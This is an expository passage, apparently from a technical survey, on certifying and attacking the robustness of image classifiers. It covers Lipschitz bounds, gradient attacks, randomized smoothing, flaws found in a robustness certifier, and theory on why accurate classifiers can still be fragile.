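In the example, the output changes at a rate of 1 with each input when $x_1 < x_2$. When $x_1 > x_2$, the rates are −1 and 3. If each input can move by up to $\varepsilon$, the output changes most where $x_1 > x_2$, by up to $(1 + 3)\varepsilon$, so the exact ℓ∞ constant is 4. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the output can fall by at most 2 from its value of 2.5 at the centre, which proves $y \ge 0.5$.

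Finding the exact constant of a large network is itself hard. A quicker alternative is to multiply the constants of the layers. Each unit in the example adds or subtracts two inputs, so its value changes by at most $2\varepsilon$, and the ReLU cannot enlarge that change. The last layer has weights of 1 and −2, so it can enlarge a change by a factor of 3. The product is 6, which proves only that $y \ge 2.5 - 3 = -0.5$. The product is too high because the two units cannot both change by $2\varepsilon$ at the same time. For example, when $x_1$ rises and $x_2$ falls by the same amount, the difference changes but the sum stays the same.

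| Method | Bound on the output | Proves the class stable? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.5, 3.5] | No |
| Linear relaxation with α = 0 | [0.5, 3.5] | Yes |
| Exact Lipschitz constant, 4 | [0.5, 4.5] | Yes |
| Product of the layers, 6 | [−0.5, 5.5] | No |
| Exact range | [0.5, 3.5] | Yes |

Dividing the output at the centre by the constant gives a certified radius, a distance within which the class cannot change. The exact constant gives 2.5/4 = 0.625, and the product gives 2.5/6 ≈ 0.417. This network's critical radius is exactly 0.625, because the output at (1.625, 0.375) is zero.

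With several classes, the leading score can fall while a rival's score rises, so the constant needs an extra factor. Brau and colleagues state the general certificate as

$$\text{certified radius} = \frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{2^{1/q}\,L},$$

where $L$ is the constant for all the scores together and $q$ depends on the distance. The denominator is $2L$ for ℓ∞ and $\sqrt{2}\,L$ for ℓ2. One run of the network supplies the scores, so the certificate costs almost nothing once $L$ is known.

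For an ordinary trained network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives such a large estimate of $L$ that the certified radius is tiny. A tiny radius may mean that the prediction is fragile or only that the estimate is poor. The certificates are useful mainly when developers limit each layer's constant during training.

### Searching for failures

Brau and colleagues note that perturbations that cause misclassification take little compute to find, but that random trials rarely produce them unless the perturbations are large.

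Gradient search is more effective. The program repeatedly computes how fast the margin changes with each input, moves all inputs a small step in the direction that lowers the margin, and returns any input that has left the perturbation set to the edge of the set. The standard version is projected gradient descent (PGD).

Starting at (1.1, 0.9) in the small network, the search raises $x_1$ and lowers $x_2$ until it reaches the true minimum of 0.5 at (1.5, 0.5). But if it starts at the centre, $x_1 - x_2$ is zero, and most software treats the slope of a ReLU at zero as zero. The difference unit then adds nothing to the gradient, so the search lowers both inputs equally and stops at (0.5, 0.5), where the output is 1.5. It also stops there from any start with $x_1 < x_2$.

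A search that stops at the wrong point can miss an error. If the constant in the formula were −0.5 instead of 0.5, every output would be lower by 1. A search from the centre would stop at an output of 0.5 and find no failure, although the output at (1.5, 0.5) would be −0.5.

Researchers call it gradient masking when a network's gradients mislead a search in this way. One remedy is to run several different attacks. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, describes AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled in 2020. One of the four, Square Attack, uses no gradients. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 defended classifiers, and in all but one case they found lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

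AutoAttack can also miss failures. Talluri cites a later attack by Guo and colleagues that was stronger than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Accuracy measured under AutoAttack is therefore still an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, though a better one than a single gradient search provides.

Certificates give the corresponding lower limit on robust accuracy. In Maleki and Adibi's results for an MNIST classifier, a fast linear verifier certified 14% of the images, and a slower semidefinite one certified 22%. Running the slower verifier only on images that the fast one could not certify brought the total to 36%. The upper limit was 48%, so the true robust accuracy is between 36% and 48%.

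The total of 36% is the sum of 14% and 22%, so the two verifiers must have certified almost no images in common. In theory the tighter verifier certifies every image the looser one can, but its calculation often failed to converge. An image may therefore be uncertified because it is fragile or because the verifier failed.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses the network to build a smoothed classifier, whose behaviour is much easier to bound than the original network's. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each copy and returns the class predicted most often. This method doesn't require analysing the network's layers.

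Suppose the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value and the winning class gets at least a share $p$ of the votes, where $p$ is above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter showed in 2019 that the smoothed prediction cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, a share of 0.99 gives a radius of $2.33\sigma$.

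Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a large network, so we have to estimate it from a sample, and the certificate holds only with high probability. If the network assigns the same class to all of 1,000 noisy copies, we can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of $2.46\sigma$. If it does so for 100,000 copies, the radius is $3.81\sigma$, only about 55% larger for 100 times as many runs.

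The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network. If the original network misclassifies only a tiny region close to an image, random noise almost never lands there, so the region has almost no effect on the vote. The smoothed classifier can therefore have a valid certificate even though the original network makes a mistake well within the certified radius. Anyone who relies on the certificate must deploy the smoothed classifier, which runs the network many times for each prediction.

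### Trading certainty for tighter bounds

PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, applies random sampling to the original network. Linear relaxation needs lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ on the input to every ReLU, and outer bounds on that input are often too wide. PT-LiRPA runs the network on many random inputs from the perturbation set, records the lowest and highest input to each ReLU, and widens this interval by an estimate of what the sample missed. It then passes the widened intervals to an ordinary linear relaxation method.

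Marzari and colleagues compared the resulting bounds with exact ones on an MNIST classifier small enough for a mixed-integer solver. They used one image and 350,000 random inputs. These are the intervals for its ten scores:

| Output | α-CROWN | α-CROWN with PT-LiRPA | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−17.77, −15.2] | [−17.44, −15.38] | [−17.26, −15.49] |
| 2 | [36.38, 39.45] | [36.66, 39.33] | [36.94, 39.06] |
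| 3 | [−7.17, −3.83] | [−6.92, −4.11] | [−6.64, −4.39] |
| 4 | [3.12, 6.56] | [3.26, 6.1] | [3.39, 5.95] |
| 5 | [2.53, 5.97] | [2.94, 5.74] | [3.18, 5.61] |
| 6 | [−15.37, −11.92] | [−15.12, −12.26] | [−14.97, −12.45] |
| 7 | [−11.08, −8.12] | [−10.85, −8.29] | [−10.65, −8.49] |
| 8 | [11.72, 14.82] | [11.98, 14.59] | [12.11, 14.34] |
| 9 | [−5.31, −2.5] | [−5.08, −2.77] | [−4.97, −2.91] |
| 10 | [−18.31, −14.72] | [−18.07, −15.03] | [−17.94, −15.24] |

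On average, the α-CROWN intervals are 39% wider than the exact ones. With PT-LiRPA they are 16% wider, and all ten still contain the exact range. The extra width doesn't affect the prediction here, because even with α-CROWN alone, output 2 stays above 36 and no other output can exceed 15. Tighter bounds matter when the leading score is much closer to the others.

An α-CROWN interval always contains the true output range, but a PT-LiRPA interval may miss part of it. The loss of certainty depends on which of two guarantees one uses.

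The weaker guarantee uses the sampled intervals without widening them, and its bound holds, with a chosen probability, for at least a chosen share of the perturbation set. For one end of one unit's interval, 4,603 random inputs are enough to be 99% confident that the unit's value stays within the limit for at least 99.9% of the set. But the remaining 0.1% could include a misclassified input. In the small network with two inputs, only one six-hundredth of the box produces an output below 0.6, although the minimum is 0.5.

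Marzari and colleagues argue that strict verification is too conservative because it treats a single misclassified input the same as a large faulty region. This objection is reasonable if the changes come from random noise, but weaker if they come from an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs that a guarantee for 99.9% of the set leaves out.

The stronger guarantee covers the whole set and uses extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. The gaps between the lowest sampled values are used to estimate how far below them the true minimum lies. If $m$ is the number of units and $p$ is the error probability allowed at each end of a unit's interval, all the limits hold at once with probability at least $1 - 2mp$. This depends on an assumption about how the sampled values are distributed near their minimum, and the formula is only approximate for a finite sample.

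The allowed error per unit must also be very small. A network with 1,000 units needs $p$ to be at most 0.000005 for an overall confidence of 99%. In the experiment before the ten-score comparison, Marzari and colleagues set $p$ to 0.01, which makes $1 - 2mp$ fall to zero at 50 units. The agreement with the exact intervals is therefore better evidence for those ten results than the formula is.

On the two competition benchmarks, Marzari and colleagues set the overall confidence to at least 99%. PT-LiRPA settled every case, including two from CIFAR-10 and six from TinyImageNet that the strict verifier had not settled, all of which it classified as safe. Marzari and colleagues describe the loss of confidence as 0.01%, but a confidence of at least 99% allows an error probability of up to 1%. These eight results are statistical, so a counterexample could still exist.

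### Certifiers that certify too much

Even a strict certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it is flawed. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program by Leino and colleagues that issues Lipschitz certificates for the ℓ2 distance. They found three ways to make it certify unstable predictions.

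The most damaging flaw affected networks with small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST classifier with 98.45% accuracy and repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer while doubling those in its last layer, so that the changes cancelled out. The classifier was no more robust than before, but the program now certified a robust accuracy of 98.42% for perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 1.58. They then found altered copies within that distance that changed the prediction for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, even though the program had certified all 8,682 as robust. The true robust accuracy was therefore at most 13.2%.

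The cause was a safeguard against division by zero. To estimate a layer's constant, the program repeatedly multiplied a vector by the layer's weights, then divided the result by its length to rescale it to length 1. Before each division, it added 0.000000001 to the length. When the weights were small enough, this number was larger than the length itself, so the rescaled vector was too short and the estimated constant was too low.

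The second flaw was that the program certified a prediction at any perturbation size if all the scores were equal, although an image with tied scores lies on the decision boundary and has a critical radius of zero. Tobler and colleagues used gradient search to find images with tied scores for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 classifiers. The third flaw was that extremely small weights caused the computed Lipschitz constant to round to exactly zero, and the program then certified every prediction.

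Tobler and colleagues also identified a problem in the method itself. Repeated multiplication, known as power iteration, approaches a layer's constant from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too low. They replaced it with Gram iteration, which multiplies the weight matrix by its own transpose and approaches the constant from above. A layer that doubles one input and leaves another unchanged has an ℓ2 constant of 2:

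| Estimate | Power iteration, starting from (1, 1) | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| After one step | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| After two steps | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Both methods soon come close to 2, but only the estimates from Gram iteration are safe to use in a certificate.

Verifiers that don't use Lipschitz methods can also be faulty. Talluri cites He and colleagues, whose SoundnessBench tests exposed bugs in three established neural network verifiers.

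Tobler and colleagues wrote a certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. On an MNIST classifier with eight hidden layers, it certified 95.74% of the predictions as stable under perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.3, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% were stable. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, computing the Lipschitz constants took 19 hours, but each certificate then took about 8 milliseconds.

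The certifier handles only simple fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Its proof also assumes that the classifier computes with exact real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step. The certifier bounds the rounding errors in its own calculations and allows for them, but the proof does not cover changes of class caused by rounding inside the classifier.

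## Why high accuracy does not keep the output range narrow

The methods for bounding an output range all use the network's weights, its gradients or its outputs on altered images. Test accuracy contains none of this information, so the classifiers with slopes of 1 and 20 could have the same accuracy but very different output ranges.

### What accuracy leaves open

We need a further premise, such as a Lipschitz constant $L$ for the margin, to infer an output range from a test result. Test accuracy does not determine $L$ or the size of the margin before perturbation.

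High accuracy does not limit how steep the slope can be, and it can even require a steep slope. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for a handwritten 1 and −1 for a handwritten 7, and the two images are 4 apart. The output falls by 2 along the line between them, so $L$ is at least 0.5. If the images were only 0.4 apart, $L$ would be at least 5.

A low $L$ isn't enough either. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that a constant function is the most stable of all but useless for prediction. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time.

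A larger test set gives a better estimate of how often the classifier is wrong, but not of how far misclassified inputs are from correctly classified ones. Misclassified inputs can have a total probability of practically zero and still lie close to every image. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, recall that Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a number picked at random is almost never rational.

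### Many small changes that add up

An image has so many pixels that changes too small to notice in any one of them can add up to a large change in the score. If a linear score has $n$ weights, each equal to $+a$ or $-a$, and every pixel value can change by up to $\varepsilon$, the score can rise by as much as $n\varepsilon a$. As with the toy dog score, the largest rise comes from moving every pixel in the direction of its weight's sign.

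If each pixel goes up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random, most of these contributions cancel. The sum of $n$ independent terms of $\pm\varepsilon a$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon a$. The worst change is therefore larger than a typical random one by a factor of

$$\frac{n\varepsilon a}{\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon a} = \sqrt{n}.$$

| Image | Values, n | Worst change ÷ typical random change |
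|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph, 32 × 32 in colour | 3,072 | 55 |
| Photograph, 224 × 224 in colour | 150,528 | 388 |

For example, suppose a digit classifier has 784 weights of size 0.01 and outputs 0.5 for some image. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the worst change lowers the output by 0.784, to −0.284, so the class changes. A typical random change moves the output by only 0.028. A random change would have to move the output by about 18 standard deviations to reach the boundary, and the probability of that is below $10^{-69}$ by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms.

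Goodfellow and colleagues gave this explanation of adversarial examples in 2015. Dai and Gifford object that the argument is not formal. They cite Tanay and Griffin, who showed that sums over many inputs are neither necessary nor sufficient for adversarial examples.

Real networks differ from the linear picture in several ways, including having unequal weights. For ℓ∞ changes, the ratio is then $\sum|w_i| / \sqrt{\sum w_i^2}$, which ranges from 1, when only one pixel matters, to $\sqrt{n}$. For ℓ2 changes, the ratio stays near $\sqrt{n}$ regardless of the weights, because only about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of a random change's length lies along the worst direction.

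Adding pixels also doesn't widen the output range unless the total weight grows too. If we replace every pixel with a block of four copies and average each block before applying the original classifier, the output range stays exactly the same for the same $\varepsilon$ per pixel.

A ReLU network is linear only as long as the same units stay on. Over a larger perturbation set, its slope changes from region to region, so an estimate of the output range based on the slope at the original image can be too high or too low.

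### Accurate and steady under noise, yet fragile

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, proved that the same contrast holds for any input near a flat decision boundary. If the boundary is at distance $d$ and we pick a random perturbation from a ball of radius $r \ge d$, the probability that it changes the class is at most

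$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{d^2}{r^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as large as the distance to the boundary, this is about 1 in 10 million.

They then built a model in which nearly every input is both correctly classified and fragile. Each of the two classes lies inside its own ball of radius 1, and the centres are $2d$ apart along the first coordinate. Within its ball, a class can have any distribution whose density is at most $A$ times the uniform density. The classifier checks only whether the first coordinate is positive.

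Suppose $n = 10{,}000$, $d = 0.05$ and both distributions are uniform. In so many dimensions, the first coordinate of a random point in a ball is typically within about 0.01 of the centre's. The boundary is therefore five standard deviations from a typical point, and the formulas of Sutton and colleagues give an error rate below 2 in a million. But a change of length 0.1 along the first coordinate can misclassify all but about 2 in a million points. A random change of length 0.5 moves the first coordinate by only about 0.005 and causes an error in at most 0.4% of cases.

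The points are fragile because their margins are small compared with the size of the perturbation, not because this classifier is steep. If its output is the first coordinate, its Lipschitz constant is 1.

Sutton and colleagues also prove more general theorems, which allow arbitrary data and boundaries that are moderately bent planes. These theorems show that most inputs are fragile only if most of the data lie near the boundary, so they do not explain why the data would lie there.

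The gap between the classes keeps random tests from revealing the fragility. When Sutton and colleagues replaced the balls with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces, the rate of errors caused by random noise did not fall to zero as the number of dimensions grew.

For their experiments, they trained a separate network for each pair of classes in CIFAR-10, in Fashion MNIST and in a selection of German traffic signs. They also took two ready-made ImageNet networks. For every correctly classified image they moved along the gradient until the class changed, up to a length of 5, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 5 or 10 times as long as the successful one. The figures for pairs are medians over several pairs of classes, all on test images:

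| Data | Test accuracy | Share the attack could change | Of these, changed by noise 5 times as long | 10 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 pairs | 95.8% | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion MNIST pairs | 99.4% | 53.0% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic sign pairs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | 1.4% |

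The smallest successful attacks on CIFAR-10 test images had an average length between 0.35, for cats and dogs, and 1.47, for cars and horses.

These results fit the general pattern but not the formula for a flat boundary. With 2,000 tries per image, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the output, noise ten times as long should have changed the output for at most 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 images, but it did so for 40.6%. Either the boundaries are curved or the attack overestimated the distance to them. The attack tried only one direction per image, and if the boundary was a little over a third closer than it found, even a flat boundary would produce roughly the observed rate.

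Training on noisy CIFAR-10 images barely reduced the networks' fragility, and strong noise lowered their accuracy sharply. Sutton and colleagues conclude that defences based on random noise, including randomized smoothing, need exponentially more samples as the number of pixels grows. This objection is sound for using noise to search for an ordinary network's errors, but it does not apply to a smoothed classifier's certificate, which depends on the share of votes and does not require finding a rare misclassified input.

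### Distance to the nearest error

Some researchers study how far a typical image is from the nearest input that a classifier gets wrong. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) trace this work to Gilmer and colleagues, who studied data on concentric spheres.

On a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions, the coordinates of a random point have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Errors are farthest from the other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. If the cap holds a share $\mu$ of the sphere, it starts at a height of about $z/\sqrt{n}$ above the equator, where $z$ is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability $\mu$. The whole hemisphere containing the cap is within about that distance of it, so at least half of all points are within about $z/\sqrt{n}$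 of an error, however the errors are arranged.

On such data, with $n = 150{,}528$ and an error rate of 0.5%, $z$ is 2.58 and the distance to the nearest error is 0.0066. Lowering the error rate by a factor of 5,000, to one in a million, raises $z$ to 4.75 and the distance to 0.0122, which is less than double.

Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples are a natural consequence of test error in noise. The arithmetic is simple for a flat boundary. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value causes errors at a rate $p$ below one half, the boundary is at a distance of

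$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

which is the randomized smoothing formula in reverse. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away. In a 224 × 224 colour image, the noise itself has a length of about 39.

Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to classifiers without test errors. They assumed that the images of a class are spread over the cube of all possible pixel values with a density of at most $U$, and that the classifier assigns less than half the cube to that class. An image of the class is then misclassified, or within an ℓ2 distance $\varepsilon$ of an input that gets another label, with probability at least

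$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

If images are evenly spread, $U$ is 1 and at least 99.3% of them are within a distance of 1. By comparison, two random points in a cube with 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real images are not spread out in this way. They fitted a box around each class in three collections: vegetable seeds, dishes of food and AI-generated pictures. For the seeds at 96 × 96 pixels, the average class fitted into a box with a volume of roughly $e^{-80{,}000}$, compared with 1 for the cube. $U$ is then so large that the formula gives a negative number, from which we can't infer anything about a probability. The volumes are rough because each class of seeds had only 300 original pictures, and the researchers made 100 altered versions of each. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor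 for the theorem to be useful here.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attacks got easier as image resolution rose. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, on the same pictures at sizes from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400, and measured the average squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool a network in 90% of cases. This fell as resolution rose, partly because of the choice of measure. The largest images have 39 times as many pixels as the smallest, so for a change of the same ℓ2 length, the average squared change per value is 39 times smaller. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and data or from the design of the networks.

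Salvatore and colleagues propose a different geometric cause. They sampled inputs that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned to one class with a probability above 90%. These inputs varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photographs of a class vary in about 10 to 20. A set with so many dimensions fills nearly all the space, so every image should be close to it. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250 for the most robust.

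This evidence is a correlation, and the sampling method may have produced part of it. Each sample started as random noise and moved until the network was confident. If a network is fragile, a short move is enough, so the samples keep most of the variety of the noise. The simplified model that Salvatore and colleagues use to link dimension and distance also does not explain attacks as small as real ones. Even when the set has the full number of dimensions, a random point in the model is about 7 away from it, while an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74.

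### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label of an ordinary image but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training for accuracy favors any patterns that help predict the label, even fragile ones.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) list the experiment behind this claim among the facts that any theory of adversarial examples has to explain. Ilyas and colleagues altered images slightly so that a network assigned them a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The training set would look mislabelled to a person, but the new network classified ordinary images correctly, so the small alterations must have contained patterns that go with the assigned class in ordinary images too.

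A test in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) only partly supports this. It compares networks trained on the coarse structure of photographs with networks trained on only the fine detail. Both reached high accuracy on their training images, but the networks trained on fine detail were less robust and did worse on new images. Networks can clearly learn from fragile detail, but the detail in this test did not predict as well as the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

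Gorton and Lewis propose superposition as a mechanism inside the network. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. An attacker can add a little of many other features, each of which contributes slightly to the target feature. These contributions add up as they do across pixels in a linear score.

They tested this on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability each affected the other. For ResNet18, an image classifier, they could test only whether this training reduces superposition. They also had to measure superposition indirectly, by how accurately a second network could break the classifier's internal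 values down into separate features.

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) used the same kind of small network and chose in advance which 70 of the 100 features would be fragile. Training on attacked inputs made the network drop exactly those 70, while ordinary training dropped none at two of the four settings. The design made this result very likely. The fragile features never exceeded 0.2, while the others reached 6, and the attack had a length of about 1 at these settings, so it could overwhelm any fragile feature. The task was also reconstruction, not classification, so the result is weak evidence about image classifiers.

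### Whether accuracy and stability conflict in principle

If some predictive features are fragile, a classifier that ignores them may lose accuracy. According to *Ignition Phase* (2025), a paper on robust training, Tsipras and colleagues gave this trade-off between robustness and accuracy a theoretical basis. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) constructs simple cases in which the two conflict.

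An invented data set shows how such a conflict can arise. Each image has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) in 95% of images and the opposite label in the rest. Each image also has 10,000 weak features, each equal to 0.03 times the label plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.

The average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label in 99.87% of images. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, accuracy falls to 0.13%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

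| Classifier | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ size 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Strong feature only | 95% | 95% |

No other classifier can have a robust accuracy above 95% here, however much training data or computing power a developer has. A shift of 0.03 against the label turns the weak features into pure noise, so only the strong feature still carries information about the label. Any classifier with accuracy above 95% on this data must therefore have a lower robust accuracy.

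Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that common image data sets are not like this, because images of different classes are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and stable. The underlying argument is short. Suppose every image of one class is at least $2r$ away from every image of the other. Let $d_+(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest image of the positive class and $d_-(x)$ the distance to the nearest of the negative class, and define

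$$g(x) = \frac{d_-(x) - d_+(x)}{2}.$$

Moving $x$ by some amount changes each distance by at most that amount, so $g$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. At a positive image, $d_+$ is zero and $d_-$ is at least $2r$, so $g$ is at least $r$. A perturbation smaller than $r$ therefore cannot change the class, and the same holds for negative images.

This proves that a classifier can be accurate and stable on the images used to build it, but it proves less about new images. Two images from the invented data set almost always differ by more than 4 in at least one weak feature, so any realistic sample would easily pass the separation test at $\varepsilon = 0.06$. Robust accuracy on new images could still not exceed 95%. Separation between images in a data set is therefore evidence against an unavoidable trade-off only if the classes they come from are separated too.

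Human vision is further evidence that the two goals are compatible for photographs, since the changes that fool networks generally don't fool people. But nobody can run a gradient search on a person, so people have not faced an equally strong attack.

In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove a limit on how much accuracy a classifier must lose to be robust, measured by the distance between its decision boundary and that of the most accurate possible classifier for the same two classes. If the family of classifiers is rich enough, the greatest distance between the two boundaries is at most proportional to $\varepsilon$ or $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, depending on how smooth the most accurate classifier's boundary is. They note that earlier results in which robustness and accuracy are incompatible concerned simpler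 families.

They measure the position of the boundary, not the share of images classified correctly. A small shift in the boundary can lower accuracy more when more images lie near it. Many images in the invented data set lie near the ideal boundary, so accuracy could fall by almost five percentage points even if the shift were limited to a small amount.

### The 2021 impossibility theorem

Dai and Gifford's theorem covers every possible classifier, including a perfect one. It applies to any class that contains at least one and at most half of all the images that a computer can store. Because these images are not just photographs, the theorem does not rule out robust classifiers altogether, although the paper's title seems to.

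For images of $n \times n$ pixels with $h$ colour channels, the theorem limits the fraction of a class that can be stable. For any positive $c$, a fraction smaller than $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in the class keep their label under every change to $2 + c\sqrt{h}\,n$ of the $hn^2$ stored values. This bound is 1% when $c \approx 1.63$. For 224 × 224 colour images, changing at most about 634 of the 150,528 values, or 0.4%, can then change the label of more than 99% of the class.

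The altered values can move all the way from black to white, so these changes may be easy to see. For the ℓ2 distance, a second theorem gives a size of

$$c + \frac{2n\sqrt{h}}{2^b},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits per value and the stable share is now below $2e^{-c^2/2}$. With 8 bits and a stable share of 1%, the size is about 6.3 for these images and 3.7 for CIFAR-10. The customary ℓ2 size for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than a seventh of that. For ℓ∞ the theorem gives only the trivial size of 1, the full range from black to white.

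The perturbations are small in that they become negligible compared with the distance between two random images as $n$ grows. Dai and Gifford also show that the rate at which the perturbation size grows with $n$ cannot be improved for classifiers in general. For example, if a classifier only checks whether an image is brighter or darker than average, its output for most images does not change under perturbations of the same order.

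Nearly all the images counted look like static. A classifier could be stable around every photograph and still satisfy the theorem, because photographs are a negligible share of the total. The theorem also applies to a person who labels pictures on a screen. If the person gives no label to static, and static makes up more than half of all possible images, most labelled images are a small change away from an unlabelled one. Dai and Gifford compare this to line drawings, in which changing relatively few pixels adds a recognisable object. They conclude that a computer vision system that matches human vision should not be robust to every small change, because some small changes also alter people's judgments.

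## Images near the decision boundary

Dai and Gifford's comparison with line drawings concerns images for which a small change ought to change the label. If classifiers failed only on such images, a wide output range would do little harm. Whether their failures are limited to these images depends on what makes an image borderline. The word has three meanings, and an image that is borderline in one sense is often not borderline in another.

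### Three meanings of "borderline"

From here on, a "borderline" image is one with a small critical radius, which is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. A small change to such an image is enough to change the classifier's prediction. This is different from having a small margin, which means that the classifier's two highest scores are close together, and from being ambiguous, which means that people disagree about what the image shows.

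A large margin does not guarantee a large critical radius. Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a network whose scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1, plotting both networks' margins around the same CIFAR-10 photograph. The ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2 at the photograph, but the margin falls to zero within an ℓ2 distance of about 0.07. The Lipschitz-bounded network has a certified radius of about 0.24, which is its margin divided by √2, so its margin is only about 0.34.

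| | ResNet-56 | Lipschitz-bounded network |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 10.2 | about 0.34 |
| Softmax probability of the top class | at least 99.96% | at most about 58% |
| Critical radius | at most about 0.07 | at least about 0.24 |

The ResNet-56 has the larger margin and the higher probability on this photograph, but it takes a change at least three times as large to alter the other network's prediction. The ResNet-56's margin falls at an average rate of about 146 per unit of distance on the way to the boundary, while the other network's margin can't fall faster than 1.41. This one photograph is enough to show that the network with the larger margin can have the smaller critical radius.

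Some researchers design two-class networks whose score equals the distance to the decision boundary, at least for images near it. For those images, the margin equals the critical radius. In an ordinary network, the margin is at best a rough guide to the critical radius, because the slope of the score differs from image to image.

Ambiguity to people is a separate property, and it is rare in MNIST. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) had 40 people label digits, including 100 unaltered test images. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. If only digits that people find ambiguous were near the decision boundary, almost no MNIST digits would be near it.

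### Why there must be a boundary

Every classifier that uses more than one class has inputs at which an arbitrarily small change alters the prediction. Suppose a classifier labels image $a$ "cat" and image $b$ "dog". Blend them by setting

$$x(t) = (1 - t)\,a + t\,b$$

and let $t$ go from 0 to 1. Each blend is a valid input, because its pixel values lie between those of $a$ and $b$. The prediction starts as "cat" and ends as "dog", so there is a first point $t^*$ at which it stops being "cat". Inputs labelled "cat" and inputs with another label both lie arbitrarily close to $x(t^*)$. If the scores are continuous, the "cat" score ties with another score there.

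Even for a very smooth classifier, any input within a distance $\delta$ of $x(t^*)$ has a critical radius of at most $\delta$. The classifier $g(x) = x$ from the first section is stable up to a distance of 1 around both test inputs, but at $x = 0.01$ a change of just over 0.01 reverses its prediction. Brau and colleagues note that the label cannot have a Lipschitz constant, even when the scores do.

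Stored images have only 256 levels per value, so a change can't be arbitrarily small. But changing one value by one level at a time still turns $a$ into $b$, in at most 783,360 steps for a CIFAR-10 image. The label must change at one of these steps, so two images that differ by one level in one value get different labels.

The argument requires a connected input space, where a path joins any two inputs. The set of all pixel arrays is connected, but the set of photographs within it may not be. If photographs of different classes are as well separated as Yang and colleagues argue, a classifier could be stable around every photograph. So although no useful classifier can be stable everywhere, how many real images lie close to its boundary is a separate question.

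### Measuring critical radii

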